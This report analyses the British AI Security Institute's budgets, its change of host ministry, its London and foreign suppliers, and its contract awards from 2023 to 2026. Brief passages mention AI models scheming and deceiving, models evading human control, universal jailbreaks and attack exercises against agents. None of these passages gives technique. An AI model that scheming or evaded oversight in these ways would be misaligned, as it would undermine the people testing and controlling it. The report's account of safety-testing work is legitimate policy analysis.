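# The British government as client and partner of London's independent AI safety organisations

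## The government bodies that buy and the London organisations that supply

Since 2023 the British government has paid outside organisations to help it test and understand the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its main buyer is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside central government. The suppliers include consultancies, foreign specialists, and London nonprofits and firms that work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from people misusing AI or from AI behaving in ways its makers did not intend. Here, an "independent" safety organisation is one that belongs to neither the state nor a developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most advanced models.

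It is unclear whether government demand drew London's safety groups towards testing and policy work that they would otherwise have done less of. It is also unclear whether a group that relies on a single national customer can still criticise that customer and choose its own research.

### The buyer and its budgets

AISI has had four names. It began in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of public money, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, that companies use to build other products.) Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. In September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, after "frontier" models, which are those at the current limit of capability. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce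 (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the technical tests of such models, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

The Taskforce had kept its second name for about two months when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), opens by comparing the release of ChatGPT to the shock of Sputnik. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI. Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) reported that the institute took over safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept the job of finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up national AI capability.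 The original £100 million therefore belonged to a body with a wider mission than AISI's, so it is a poor baseline for AISI's later budgets.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better described a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

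At AISI's launch in 2023, Sunak promised to invest in AI safety for the rest of the decade (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). AISI had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million for each of the next four years, £240 million in total, "to maintain current operations". That is a 9% cash cut followed by a freeze, and inflation would reduce its value further. In the same table, the budget of ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, more than doubles from £184 million to £400 million. DSIT described all these figures as a guide and kept the right to move money between years and programmes, but a supplier reading them in late 2025 had no reason to expect AISI's budget to grow.

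A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI as part of the Budget, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates to 28 October 2026. The sum is twice AISI's planned annual budget of £60 million. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, so its effect on annual spending is uncertain. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. The Treasury said the money was for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. It set aside no share for outside suppliers, and AISI could spend most of the money on its own staff and computing.

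AISI will be one of several government buyers. The same Budget package includes £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, of which £25 million is a challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. Some of AISI's suppliers could plausibly sell to these programmes too.

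### Which ministry hosts AISI

For three years DSIT housed the Taskforce and then AISI, and signed most of the contracts. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government decided to break up DSIT. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and took on much of DSIT's science and innovation work.

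Official pages from the following months look contradictory. The Cabinet Office and BIST jointly issued the AI minister's speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), and the Commons committee that shadows BIST reported on AI safety in November. On 30 November, AISI's own website carried *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by AISI's two directors, above an outdated footer that still placed AISI within DSIT.

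The evidence favours the Cabinet Office over DSIT as AISI's host. The July fact sheet is the only one of these documents that assigns AISI to a ministry, and the Cabinet Office has since acted like the host by publishing *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) on 23 September. But the fact sheet gives no transfer date, so it is unclear how much of the move is complete, and DSIT's name may stay on AISI's paperwork for some time.

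The July changes created an "AI Taskforce" in the prime minister's office to drive the government's overall AI strategy. It is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce, although Leung, who helped build AISI, now advises the new one on security.

### What AISI does itself, and why it buys help

AISI does much of its work in-house. Its core product is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, usually consisting of software, tasks and a scoring method. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. AISI also ran a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000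 participants, and it rehearses AI emergencies with national security officials. It gives away its tools. The best known is Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations, which other governments, companies and academics now use.

The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million in grants for outside research. Its research includes cyber misuse, model safeguards, and whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade human control.

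Even a body with these resources needs to buy from outside, partly because of pay. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), in its second progress report, called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge and admitted that it could not match what companies paid. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, he found one frontier AI researcher in the department, with three years' experience. By the end of October he counted 150 years of experience across the team. Total years of experience is a flattering measure of a small team, since a few senior people supply most of it, but the growth was still fast.

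The range of subjects is harder to cover by hiring. Testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen requires biosecurity specialists, and testing whether it can break into a network requires professional penetration testers. AISI may need a skill for four months and then not again for a year. Outside help also lets AISI test on a larger scale. In 2025 it worked with Gray Swan, an American AI security company, on an exercise in attacking AI agents, which Beaumont credited with identifying 62,000 vulnerabilities.

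Views differ on how far AISI should go in this direction. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want it to "anchor" a domestic market in AI assurance, which means checking AI systems on behalf of others. AISI would help set the requirements that firms must meet to test AI in sensitive infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. But although AISI already runs grants, they warn it against becoming a research funder, arguing that its technical staff are its scarcest asset.

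### Testing by agreement

AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Its access has depended on voluntary agreements since June 2023, when several large AI companies promised the Taskforce early access to their systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the British framework.

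Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. It had not caused the interruption and had no legal means of ending it. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI when the committee reported in November.

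An evaluation that a London firm writes for AISI is most useful when AISI can run it on a model before its public release, but neither AISI nor the firm can require developers to give that early access.

### The eleven partners of 2023

The first public list of partner organisations predates AISI. The Taskforce had named eleven by its second progress report, on 30 October 2023, and OpenMined, one of the eleven, gave the same names in its own announcement.

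| Partner | Headquarters | Field or role |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Berkeley, California | Tests for catastrophic risks, including whether a model can replicate itself |
| Redwood Research | Berkeley, California | Technical AI safety research |
| Center for AI Safety | San Francisco | Links to the wider research community |
| RAND | Santa Monica, California | Policy and security research |
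| Collective Intelligence Project | United States | Tests of models' social effects |
| Trail of Bits | New York | Cybersecurity |
| Gryphon Scientific | Maryland | Biosecurity |
| OpenMined | Describes itself as global | Software for controlled access to data and models |
| Advai | London | Finding failures in AI systems |
| Faculty | London | Applied AI |
| Apollo Research | London | Deceptive behaviour and loss of human control |

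Three of the eleven organisations had their headquarters in London. When the government first sought help with frontier AI, it found most of it abroad. The organisations that the Frontier AI Taskforce introduced in its first progress report, in early September, were all American: ARC Evals, Redwood, RAND, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. Faculty and Advai joined the list over the following weeks, and Apollo was added in the second report. Of the three London organisations, only Apollo was founded to work on risks from advanced AI.

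The October report gave no payment figures for any partner and did not separate paid suppliers from informal collaborators. The work it described varied widely. Apollo was helping the Taskforce understand how humans might lose control of AI systems. OpenMined was building infrastructure so that governments and research organisations could work on AI safety together. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project were to join the Taskforce on loan from their organisation.

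### The London suppliers

Six London organisations matter most for what follows, and they make their living in different ways.

Apollo Research tests advanced models for deception and for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It started in 2023 as a nonprofit project and has since changed its legal form. Its main early backers included the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

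Faculty is a private company that has built AI systems for businesses and public bodies since 2014. Customers' fees fund the company, and safety testing is one of its many lines of business. In January 2026, the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty.

Advai, also a private company, is much smaller and more specialised. It looks for the conditions under which AI systems fail. Its money comes from outside investment and from sales, including sales to defence customers.

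Arcadia Impact is a nonprofit that trains people for careers in AI safety and organises engineers to write evaluations, many of them for AISI's Inspect framework. Philanthropic grants provide most of its income.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a nonprofit think tank that advises governments on extreme risks, mainly from AI and biology. It too depends mostly on philanthropic donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

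The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect people and society. It is legally part of the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that set it up in 2018 and remains its main funder.

Faculty was nine years old when AISI opened, and Apollo had launched some months earlier. These dates fit badly with Cavanaugh and Camilleri's description of both as part of an "organic ecosystem" that emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit. Government did not create either organisation, though it may well have changed what they do.

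The bigger difference among the six is whether they have to sell their services. If AISI stopped buying, Advai would have to find another customer for its staff's work, while the Ada Lovelace Institute would still have the Nuffield Foundation's backing.

### Contracts, grants and unpaid partnerships

Ministers and press officers call almost any outside organisation that works with AISI a "partner". The word covers three arrangements that give the organisation very different amounts of freedom.

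Under a contract, the government specifies in writing what it wants and pays a supplier to deliver it. The supplier may have ideas about method, and good suppliers often influence the specification, but the government decides what question the work should answer. If the work does not meet the specification, the government can refuse to pay.

With a grant, the funder announces a theme and researchers propose projects within it. When the UK government opened AISI's first Challenge Fund, worth £5 million, in March 2025, it invited proposals on AI security threats such as misuse and the failure of critical systems. Applicants chose their problem from a list AISI had written, and AISI then chose among the applicants. Because a grant pays for research in an area and nobody promises a particular result, failure is more acceptable than under a contract.

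In an unpaid partnership, the two sides exchange access to models, data, staff time or a share in a publication instead of money. AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind, which Beaumont described in late 2025, provides for shared data and joint papers. Small organisations also enter such partnerships. They often get the government's name on their website and a hearing for their ideas, which can help them win paid work later.

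A press release that lists an organisation as a partner is weak evidence that the organisation received public money. A contract notice or a list of grant awards is much better evidence, and it usually also shows who set the research question.

### Three senses of independence

People who praise a safety organisation as independent may have any of three things in mind.

Independence most commonly means independence from developers. The Taskforce's remark about homework meant that a company that stands to profit from releasing a model should not be the only judge of whether the model is safe. An organisation is independent in this sense if developers do not own it and it could afford to lose any income they provide.

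Independence from government likewise depends on whether the organisation could publish a report that embarrassed AISI or a minister and still pay its staff a year later. The type of income matters as much as the amount. A group with ten customers, one of them the government, is in a stronger position than one with a single large contract, even if both receive the same sum.

Independence in choosing research questions is easier to overlook, because an organisation can lose it without being pressured. Suppose a small team spends two years writing cyber evaluations to AISI's specification. AISI may never ask it to change a finding, but the team will finish knowing a lot about cyber evaluations and less about whatever it would otherwise have studied, and its next proposal will probably reflect that. Philanthropic money can have the same effect, since donors worried about extinction will support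 different projects from donors worried about discrimination.

An organisation can have one sort of independence without the others. A firm that sells only to AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, but it depends almost entirely on the government. A think tank with a generous donor can criticise both developers and the government, but only on subjects the donor cares about.

The state is not independent of developers either. Under the October 2026 package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their systems. AISI is publicly funded but needs the companies' goodwill to get access to a model before release. When it hires a contractor with no commercial ties to any developer, the contractor's judgement may be fully independent, but the developer will still have had to permit access to the model.

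## How contracts for evaluations and research are awarded, and who wins them

AISI's researchers decide what to buy, and a commercial team that DSIT shares with the energy department runs the purchases and publishes the results on two official registers, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. Most entries are a few paragraphs long. The fullest public document is DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), a contract with RAND Europe, the Cambridge arm of the American research institute. It covers every stage from the first request to the last invoice.

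### The specification

AISI wanted to monitor the risks that arise as operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water companies, adopt AI. It asked bidders for a map of which sectors use AI and for what, an analysis of how that use could lead to harm, and a monitoring method that regulators could later take over. AISI allowed six months and up to £350,000 for the work. Bidders had to propose their own method, but it had to combine qualitative and quantitative evidence and involve regulators in the design. RAND Europe won with a price of £348,959, just under the cap (DSIT, 2026).

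Other specifications are tighter or much looser. For a set of chemistry and biology tests, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) promised the supplier, Deloitte, "detailed guidance" on each deliverable. Frontier Economics, a London consultancy, has a £3 million contract that does not specify any projects. Instead, whenever a research need comes up before January 2027, AISI issues a statement of work, which sets out the outcome it wants from one project (DSIT, 2025). AISI wanted a supplier that already understood its work, but this meant that one competition in December 2024 decided who would do two years of projects that nobody had yet defined.

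### Direct awards

Once the buyer has a specification, it can hold a competition or choose a supplier without one, which is called a direct award. The Taskforce and the early AISI mostly made direct awards, which account for eight of the ten traceable research awards from July 2023 to January 2024.

The law allowed a direct award when, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. DSIT relied on this ground in *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), a £406,100 contract with the New York cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. It used the same sentence of justification, changing only the name, for Gryphon Scientific and for FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory from which DSIT (2024) bought biology evaluations. The only explanation in Contracts Finder (2023) for Faculty's first award, of £487,325, is "a unique capability Faculty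 have", and Advai's entry has nearly the same phrase.

The claim is plausible for 2023, when few teams had tested an advanced model for dangerous abilities. Haste probably mattered too. Faculty's contract ran from 5 September to 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit closed, and its register entry links to the summit's web page. A competition would have taken much of that time.

DSIT later increased two of the early direct awards by exactly 50%. It raised its contract with Pattern Labs, an American AI security company, from £195,434 to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024), and its contract with Gryphon Scientific from $334,523 to $501,785 (DSIT, 2024). A 50% increase was the most that the procurement regulations then allowed for necessary extra work by the original contractor without a new competition. AISI seems to have wanted as much more of this work as the rules allowed.

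Direct awards became rarer after that, and DSIT gave a much fuller justification for one of them. AISI hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In April 2025 DSIT gave notice in *International Resource* (2025) that it intended to pay Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, £720,000 to recruit and pay the report's writers and production staff. DSIT argued that the writers had to answer to Bengio because ministers had appointed him, and that only a contract with his institute would ensure this. The argument is coherent, though it depends entirely on the earlier choice of chair. DSIT confirmed the decision on 19 May and waited eight working days, the period in which a rival can object, before signing.

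In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit, £63,543 to review AISI's methods of assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). DSIT again cited a lack of competition "for technical reason" and gave no detail. AISI therefore picked its own reviewer, and outsiders cannot judge the choice from the notice.

### Competition through the standing list

Since mid-2024 AISI has bought most of its research through RM6200, a dynamic purchasing system for AI. The system is a standing list of approved suppliers, which others can apply to join at any time. To run a quick competition, a department filters the list by category and invites bids from the suppliers that remain. DSIT's filters for the RAND Europe contract included "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots", so the categories may not narrow the field very precisely.

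DSIT doesn't have to advertise these competitions publicly, as it noted in *AI Safety Institute* (2024), its notice of a £400,000 award to Deloitte for biology and chemistry tests. A nonprofit that has not joined the list may first hear of a contract when the winner is announced.

The number of bidders varies widely by subject. AISI's largest cyber contract drew 18 bids. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024), which covered ordinary penetration testing of AISI's own software, recorded 14. Deloitte faced three rivals for the 2024 biology and chemistry tests and two for the later ones, which DSIT had opened to any supplier. These are only a few competitions, but they suggest that AISI can choose among many suppliers for cyber work and few for biology or chemistry. They also weaken any claim that only one supplier can do cyber evaluation, since even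 if that was true of Trail of Bits in 2023, it was no longer true within two years.

Bids for a set of cyber studies closed on 23 August 2024, and DSIT awarded the £692,955 contract to RAND Europe five months later (DSIT, 2025). A large institute can give its team other work during a wait of that length, but a nonprofit with eight staff may find that hard.

### What wins under 70/20/10

AISI awarded its largest evaluations contract to Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July 2025. The work covers what models can do in cyberattacks and how far they can act without human direction. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 13 of the 18 bids, including the winning one, came from small or medium-sized enterprises. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. Social value, which every central government contract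 has to include, means wider benefits to society from the way a supplier carries out the contract.

DSIT did not publish its formula for turning prices into points. A common formula gives the cheapest bid full marks and scales the others down in proportion, so a bid at twice the lowest price gets half the points. The table applies this formula to two invented bids, one from a small specialist team and one from a large general consultancy.

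| | Specialist team | General consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality mark out of 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Price | £2.5 million | £2.0 million |
| Social value mark out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Quality points (maximum 70) | 59.5 | 49 |
| Price points (maximum 20) | 16 | 20 |
| Social value points (maximum 10) | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | **81.5** | **77** |

The specialists win by 4.5 points although they charge 25% more and score lower on social value. To overtake them, if nothing else changed, the consultancy would have to cut its price below about £1.44 million, 42% less than the specialists charge. In general, a ten-mark lead on quality is worth seven points, and a rival with the same social value score would need to be 35% cheaper to match it.

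Weights like these favour organisations that know the subject, which should help London's safety groups. They also give bidders little reason to offer a low price when they can guess the budget. RAND Europe's bid just under the cap is consistent with this, though DSIT has not published the weights for that contract.

The registers are poor evidence that AISI's other competitions were decided on price alone. Many entries list "Price" as the sole criterion, but so do entries for direct awards with a single bidder, where there were no other bids to compare, probably because officials left a default answer in the form.

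### Who does the work behind Rethink Priorities UK

Rethink Priorities is an American research nonprofit, and the company that won the contract has its address in Eastbourne, on England's south coast. DSIT gave an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million, without explaining the difference.

A contract may name a team's fiscal sponsor instead of the team itself. A fiscal sponsor is an organisation that holds money and signs contracts for projects without a legal entity of their own. Rethink Priorities is one, and in *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* it reported that it had sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, with combined forecast spending of $6.45 million. It named Apollo Research and Epoch, an AI research group, as examples.

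The larger contract, which covers cyber and autonomy, may well have gone to a team working under the Rethink Priorities name. In December 2024, before that competition, DSIT paid Rethink Priorities £545,000 for "capture the flag" evaluations, in which a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text (DSIT, 2025). Some team under that name was therefore already building cyber tests for AISI. It is unlikely to be IAPS, an AI policy institute that Rethink Priorities also sponsors, because IAPS states that its money comes solely from nonprofit philanthropic organisations and individual donors. Apollo is in London and had already worked with AISI, but it seems a less likely winner because it specialises in deception.

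Neither DSIT nor Rethink Priorities has publicly identified the team, which could be a project Rethink Priorities sponsors or its own staff. The two awards total £5.5 million, so the team's identity matters to any calculation of London's share.

### Meetings, delivery and handover

The RAND Europe contract set five delivery dates between January and June 2026. A project schedule came first, then a map of AI use across infrastructure, draft frameworks for energy and water, a draft framework for all sectors, and finally a tested toolkit. DSIT tied its payments to these deliverables. A government project manager was to be available at least every two weeks, and RAND Europe had to answer queries within two working days. Three officials were to sign off the final work: the project manager, the research lead and the senior official responsible for the budget. If a draft needed many rounds of comments,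 RAND Europe would bear the cost of the extra work.

Under one contract, the government owns the intellectual property in everything RAND Europe delivers and makes the final decision about whether and how to publish it. RAND Europe had to prepare one version for publication and another for officials only. These terms are a significant concession for a think tank that usually publishes its findings, though other contracts may be less restrictive.

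Technical suppliers work more closely with AISI. In September 2024 DSIT hired Pattern Labs for £459,875 to study how people get past models' safeguards and how to strengthen them (DSIT, 2024). Pattern Labs was to agree the precise scope with AISI's safeguards researchers at the start, then meet one of them every week and regularly deliver reports, code and data.

On the same day, Pattern Labs won a second contract, worth £459,000, for cyber evaluations. DSIT (2024) asked it to plan a comprehensive set of tests for catastrophic misuse, explain why the set was comprehensive, and comment on other evaluations that DSIT produced. The government chose the general subject, but Pattern Labs had a large say in which dangers AISI would measure.

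The clearest handover lists are for cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. DSIT (2025) paid Hack the Box, a cybersecurity training company registered in Kent, £590,500 for ranges that imitate critical infrastructure. DSIT (2025) paid SpecOpsInc of Seattle £999,600 for ranges that imitate company networks. Both suppliers had to hand over:

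- a specification of the network that works with AISI's Inspect software
- the tasks the model has to attempt
- a worked solution to each task, which proves that the task is possible
- an automatic grader
- results from human testers and an estimate of the expertise each task requires

AISI needed the human results to tell whether a student or a veteran hacker could also complete a task that a model had completed. DSIT also told suppliers not to try out the tasks on any model that keeps logs. It gave no reason, but a logged task could end up in training data, and a later model might then pass because it had been trained on the task.

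After the handover, AISI runs the tests itself. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, a recruitment notice for its in-house group, describes using cyber ranges and many capture-the-flag tasks to test models, including before release. Suppliers build much of the equipment, while AISI staff have access to the unreleased models and produce the results.

Some contracts pay for research participants instead of software. DSIT agreed to pay up to £5 million to Prolific, one of only two bidders, which recruits volunteers for online research (DSIT, 2025). AISI planned about 20 "human uplift" studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task, with about 200 people in each. It also planned 20 to 40 larger studies of AI's effects on people.

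### Intermediaries

Late in 2024 AISI tried another way of reaching small suppliers. It paid two larger companies to find and manage them.

Smarter Society, a London company, won a £2.3 million contract in October 2024 to run an evaluation fund. AISI wanted outside teams to write tests of dangerous capabilities and so "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). Two months later the consultancy Capgemini won a £1.875 million contract as AISI's "Strategic Business Partner". AISI wanted "to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations, and it wanted a company that could do this flexibly and quickly (DSIT, 2025). Both contracts ended on 31 March 2025. DSIT had allowed up to £5.3 million for the first and £4.5 million for the second.

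In such an arrangement the government signs one contract with the intermediary, which finds specialists, subcontracts work to them and passes on part of the money. A three-person team can then work for AISI without joining RM6200 or negotiating with a ministry, and AISI doesn't have to run a separate competition for every small set of tests. The RM6200 order signed by RAND Europe requires the main supplier to choose any subcontractors openly and to pay them on the same conditions it receives from the government. If the intermediaries' contracts had similar terms, small suppliers had some protection.

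The drawback is that the public cannot see where the money goes after DSIT pays the intermediary. DSIT did not publish the names of the teams that Smarter Society or Capgemini paid, the amounts they received, or the share the intermediaries kept. It did disclose that it expected 9% of Deloitte's chemistry and biology contract, about £85,500, to go to a laboratory subcontractor, but it did not name one. A London nonprofit could have earned a large part of its income from AISI through Smarter Society without appearing in any contract notice.

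### The awards since 2023

The table lists the traceable awards made from July 2023 to 2026. "DPS" means a purchase through a dynamic purchasing system. Contracts Finder uses that label for direct purchases as well as competitions, so a DPS award did not necessarily have several bidders.

The totals below exclude the five values in brackets. Three are for support services, including legal advice from Dentons, which Local Government Lawyer reported in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute appoints law firm to £1m contract*. The other two are for a small RAND Europe study for DSIT, which may not have been for AISI, and an early award to Gryphon Scientific, which appears only on a commercial data site's page titled *Gryphon Scientific*.

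| Awarded | Supplier | Location and type | Procedure | Value | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | Trail of Bits | New York, cybersecurity | Framework | £164,700 | Contracts Finder, Aug 2023 |
| Sep 2023 | Trail of Bits | New York, cybersecurity | Framework | £88,000 | Contracts Finder, Oct 2023 |
| Sep 2023 | Faculty | London, AI firm | Direct | £487,325 | Contracts Finder, Oct 2023 |
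| Sep 2023 | Trail of Bits | New York, cybersecurity | Direct | £406,100 | DSIT, Oct 2023 |
| Sep 2023 | Advai | London, AI firm | Direct | £122,870 | Contracts Finder, Oct 2023 |
| By Oct 2023 | Gryphon Scientific | Maryland, biosecurity | Unknown | (£52,776) | *Gryphon Scientific* |
| Dec 2023 | Gryphon Scientific | Maryland, biosecurity | Direct | £392,487 | DSIT, Jan 2024 |
| Jan 2024 | Faculty | London, AI firm | Direct | £1,054,475 | DSIT, Jan 2024 |
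| Jan 2024 | Trail of Bits | New York, cybersecurity | Direct | £255,600 | DSIT, Jan 2024 |
| Jan 2024 | Pattern Labs | US, AI security | Direct | £293,151 | DSIT, Feb 2024 |
| Jan 2024 | FutureHouse | San Francisco, biology research | Direct | £235,084 | DSIT, Jan 2024 |
| May 2024 | Dentons | Law firm | Framework | (£1,000,000) | Local Government Lawyer |
| Jun 2024 | Gray Swan | US, AI security | DPS | About £440,000 | DSIT, Aug 2024 |
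| Jul 2024 | Deloitte | London, consultancy | DPS | £400,000 | DSIT, Jul 2024 |
| Sep 2024 | Pattern Labs | US, AI security | DPS | £459,000 | DSIT, Oct 2024 |
| Sep 2024 | Pattern Labs | US, AI security | DPS | £459,875 | DSIT, Oct 2024 |
| Oct 2024 | Scale AI | San Francisco, AI firm | DPS | £43,462 | DSIT, Nov 2024 |
| Oct 2024 | Faculty | London, AI firm | Tender | £298,630 | DSIT, Nov 2024 |
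| Oct 2024 | Smarter Society | London, fund manager | DPS | £2,300,000 | DSIT, Oct 2025 |
| Nov 2024 | Arcanum | Wales, security testing | Framework | (£150,000) | DSIT, Nov 2024 |
| Dec 2024 | Rethink Priorities | San Francisco, nonprofit | DPS | £545,000 | DSIT, Oct 2025 |
| Dec 2024 | Hack the Box | Kent, cybersecurity | DPS | £590,500 | DSIT, Mar 2025 |
| Dec 2024 | Capgemini | Woking, consultancy | DPS | £1,875,000 | DSIT, Jan 2025 |
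| Dec 2024 | Frontier Economics | London, consultancy | Two-stage tender | £3,000,000 | DSIT, Jan 2025 |
| Jan 2025 | SpecOpsInc | Seattle, cybersecurity | DPS | £999,600 | DSIT, Jun 2025 |
| Jan 2025 | RAND Europe | Cambridge, research institute | DPS | £692,955 | DSIT, Mar 2025 |
| Feb 2025 | Deloitte | London, consultancy | Open tender | £950,000 | DSIT, Feb 2025 |
| Mar 2025 | RAND Europe | Cambridge, research institute | DPS | (£49,800) | DSIT, Apr 2025 |
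| May 2025 | Mila | Montreal, research institute | Direct | £720,000 | DSIT, May 2025 |
| Jul 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Eastbourne, nonprofit | DPS | £5,000,000 | DSIT, Jul 2025 |
| Aug 2025 | Prolific Research USA | Delaware, study recruitment | DPS | £5,000,000 | DSIT, Sep 2025 |
| Oct 2025 | SaferAI | Paris, nonprofit | Direct | £63,543 | DSIT, Oct 2025 |
| Dec 2025 | RAND Europe | Cambridge, research institute | DPS | £348,959 | DSIT, Jan 2026 |
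| 2026 | Revelio Labs | US, workforce data | Direct | £80,000 cap | DSIT, 2026 |
| Jun 2026 | Avella Security | Security and programme support | Short-term award | (No value given) | DSIT, Jun 2026 |

The 2026 awards are few and small. Revelio Labs gives AISI a year's access to jobs data for research on AI and the labour market, and Avella Security's contract continues a support service. In January, DSIT announced a new Centre for AI Measurement (*Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026), but this is DSIT's own project, not AISI's.

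### Which suppliers received the money

The 30 research and evaluation awards add up to about £27.8 million.

| Type of supplier | Awards | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| London safety nonprofits | 0 | £0 | 0% |
| London AI firms (Faculty, Advai) | 4 | £1.96 million | 7% |
| Consultancies and fund managers | 5 | £8.53 million | 31% |
| Rethink Priorities, US and UK | 2 | £5.55 million | 20% |
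| British specialists outside London | 3 | £1.63 million | 6% |
| Foreign specialists | 16 | £10.10 million | 36% |

Suppliers with a London address received about 31% of the total, but more than three quarters of that went to Frontier Economics, Smarter Society and Deloitte, none of which specialises in AI safety.

The London AI firms Faculty and Advai won 48% of the money awarded up to January 2024, nearly all of it Faculty's, but only about 1% of the money awarded since. That 1% is a single contract, awarded to Faculty in October 2024 to study the safeguards of commercial AI systems. Direct awards account for much of the early share, and London firms mostly disappeared from the list of winners once AISI held competitions. DSIT names only winners, so it is impossible to tell whether the firms bid and lost or stopped bidding.

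London safety nonprofits may have received more than the zero recorded in the published awards. Apollo has had a contract for deception evaluations, and Arcadia Impact has had one for Inspect Evals, a shared library of tests, but searches of the registers found no award notice in either name. Money may also have reached London groups through Rethink Priorities, Smarter Society or Capgemini, which together received £9.7 million, or 35% of the total. It is very unlikely that all of this went to London safety nonprofits, given the intermediaries' fees and the other teams they could hire. The published awards therefore put the nonprofits' share between zero and 35%, though contracts without a notice could make it higher.

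Foreign specialists' share falls from 36% to 22% without one contract, AISI's agreement with Prolific. Prolific was founded in Britain, but the agreement is with its American company, and much of the money will go to the people who take part in studies.

### What the registers leave out

Contract values are often ceilings. Frontier Economics will receive £3 million only if AISI orders that much work, and DSIT told RAND Europe that it was not obliged to spend any of the contract's budget. If the Rethink Priorities UK contract stops at the initial £2.5 million, the supplier's share of the total falls from 20% to 12%. At face value, DSIT's known awards in the financial year 2025/26 total £11.1 million, equivalent to 17% of AISI's budget for that year. DSIT could have paid out much less, especially as some of the work runs into later years.

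The registers also give different values for the same contract. Contracts Finder lists Gryphon Scientific's at its increased value of £392,487, while DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024), on Find a Tender, still lists the original £267,618. Other contracts are listed twice. Faculty's first contract appears on both registers, the second time as DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), and its third appears again in a copy of the notice, DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). Anyone adding up every entry would count both contracts twice. Pattern Labs' two similar-looking awards of September 2024 are separate, with different reference numbers and different work.

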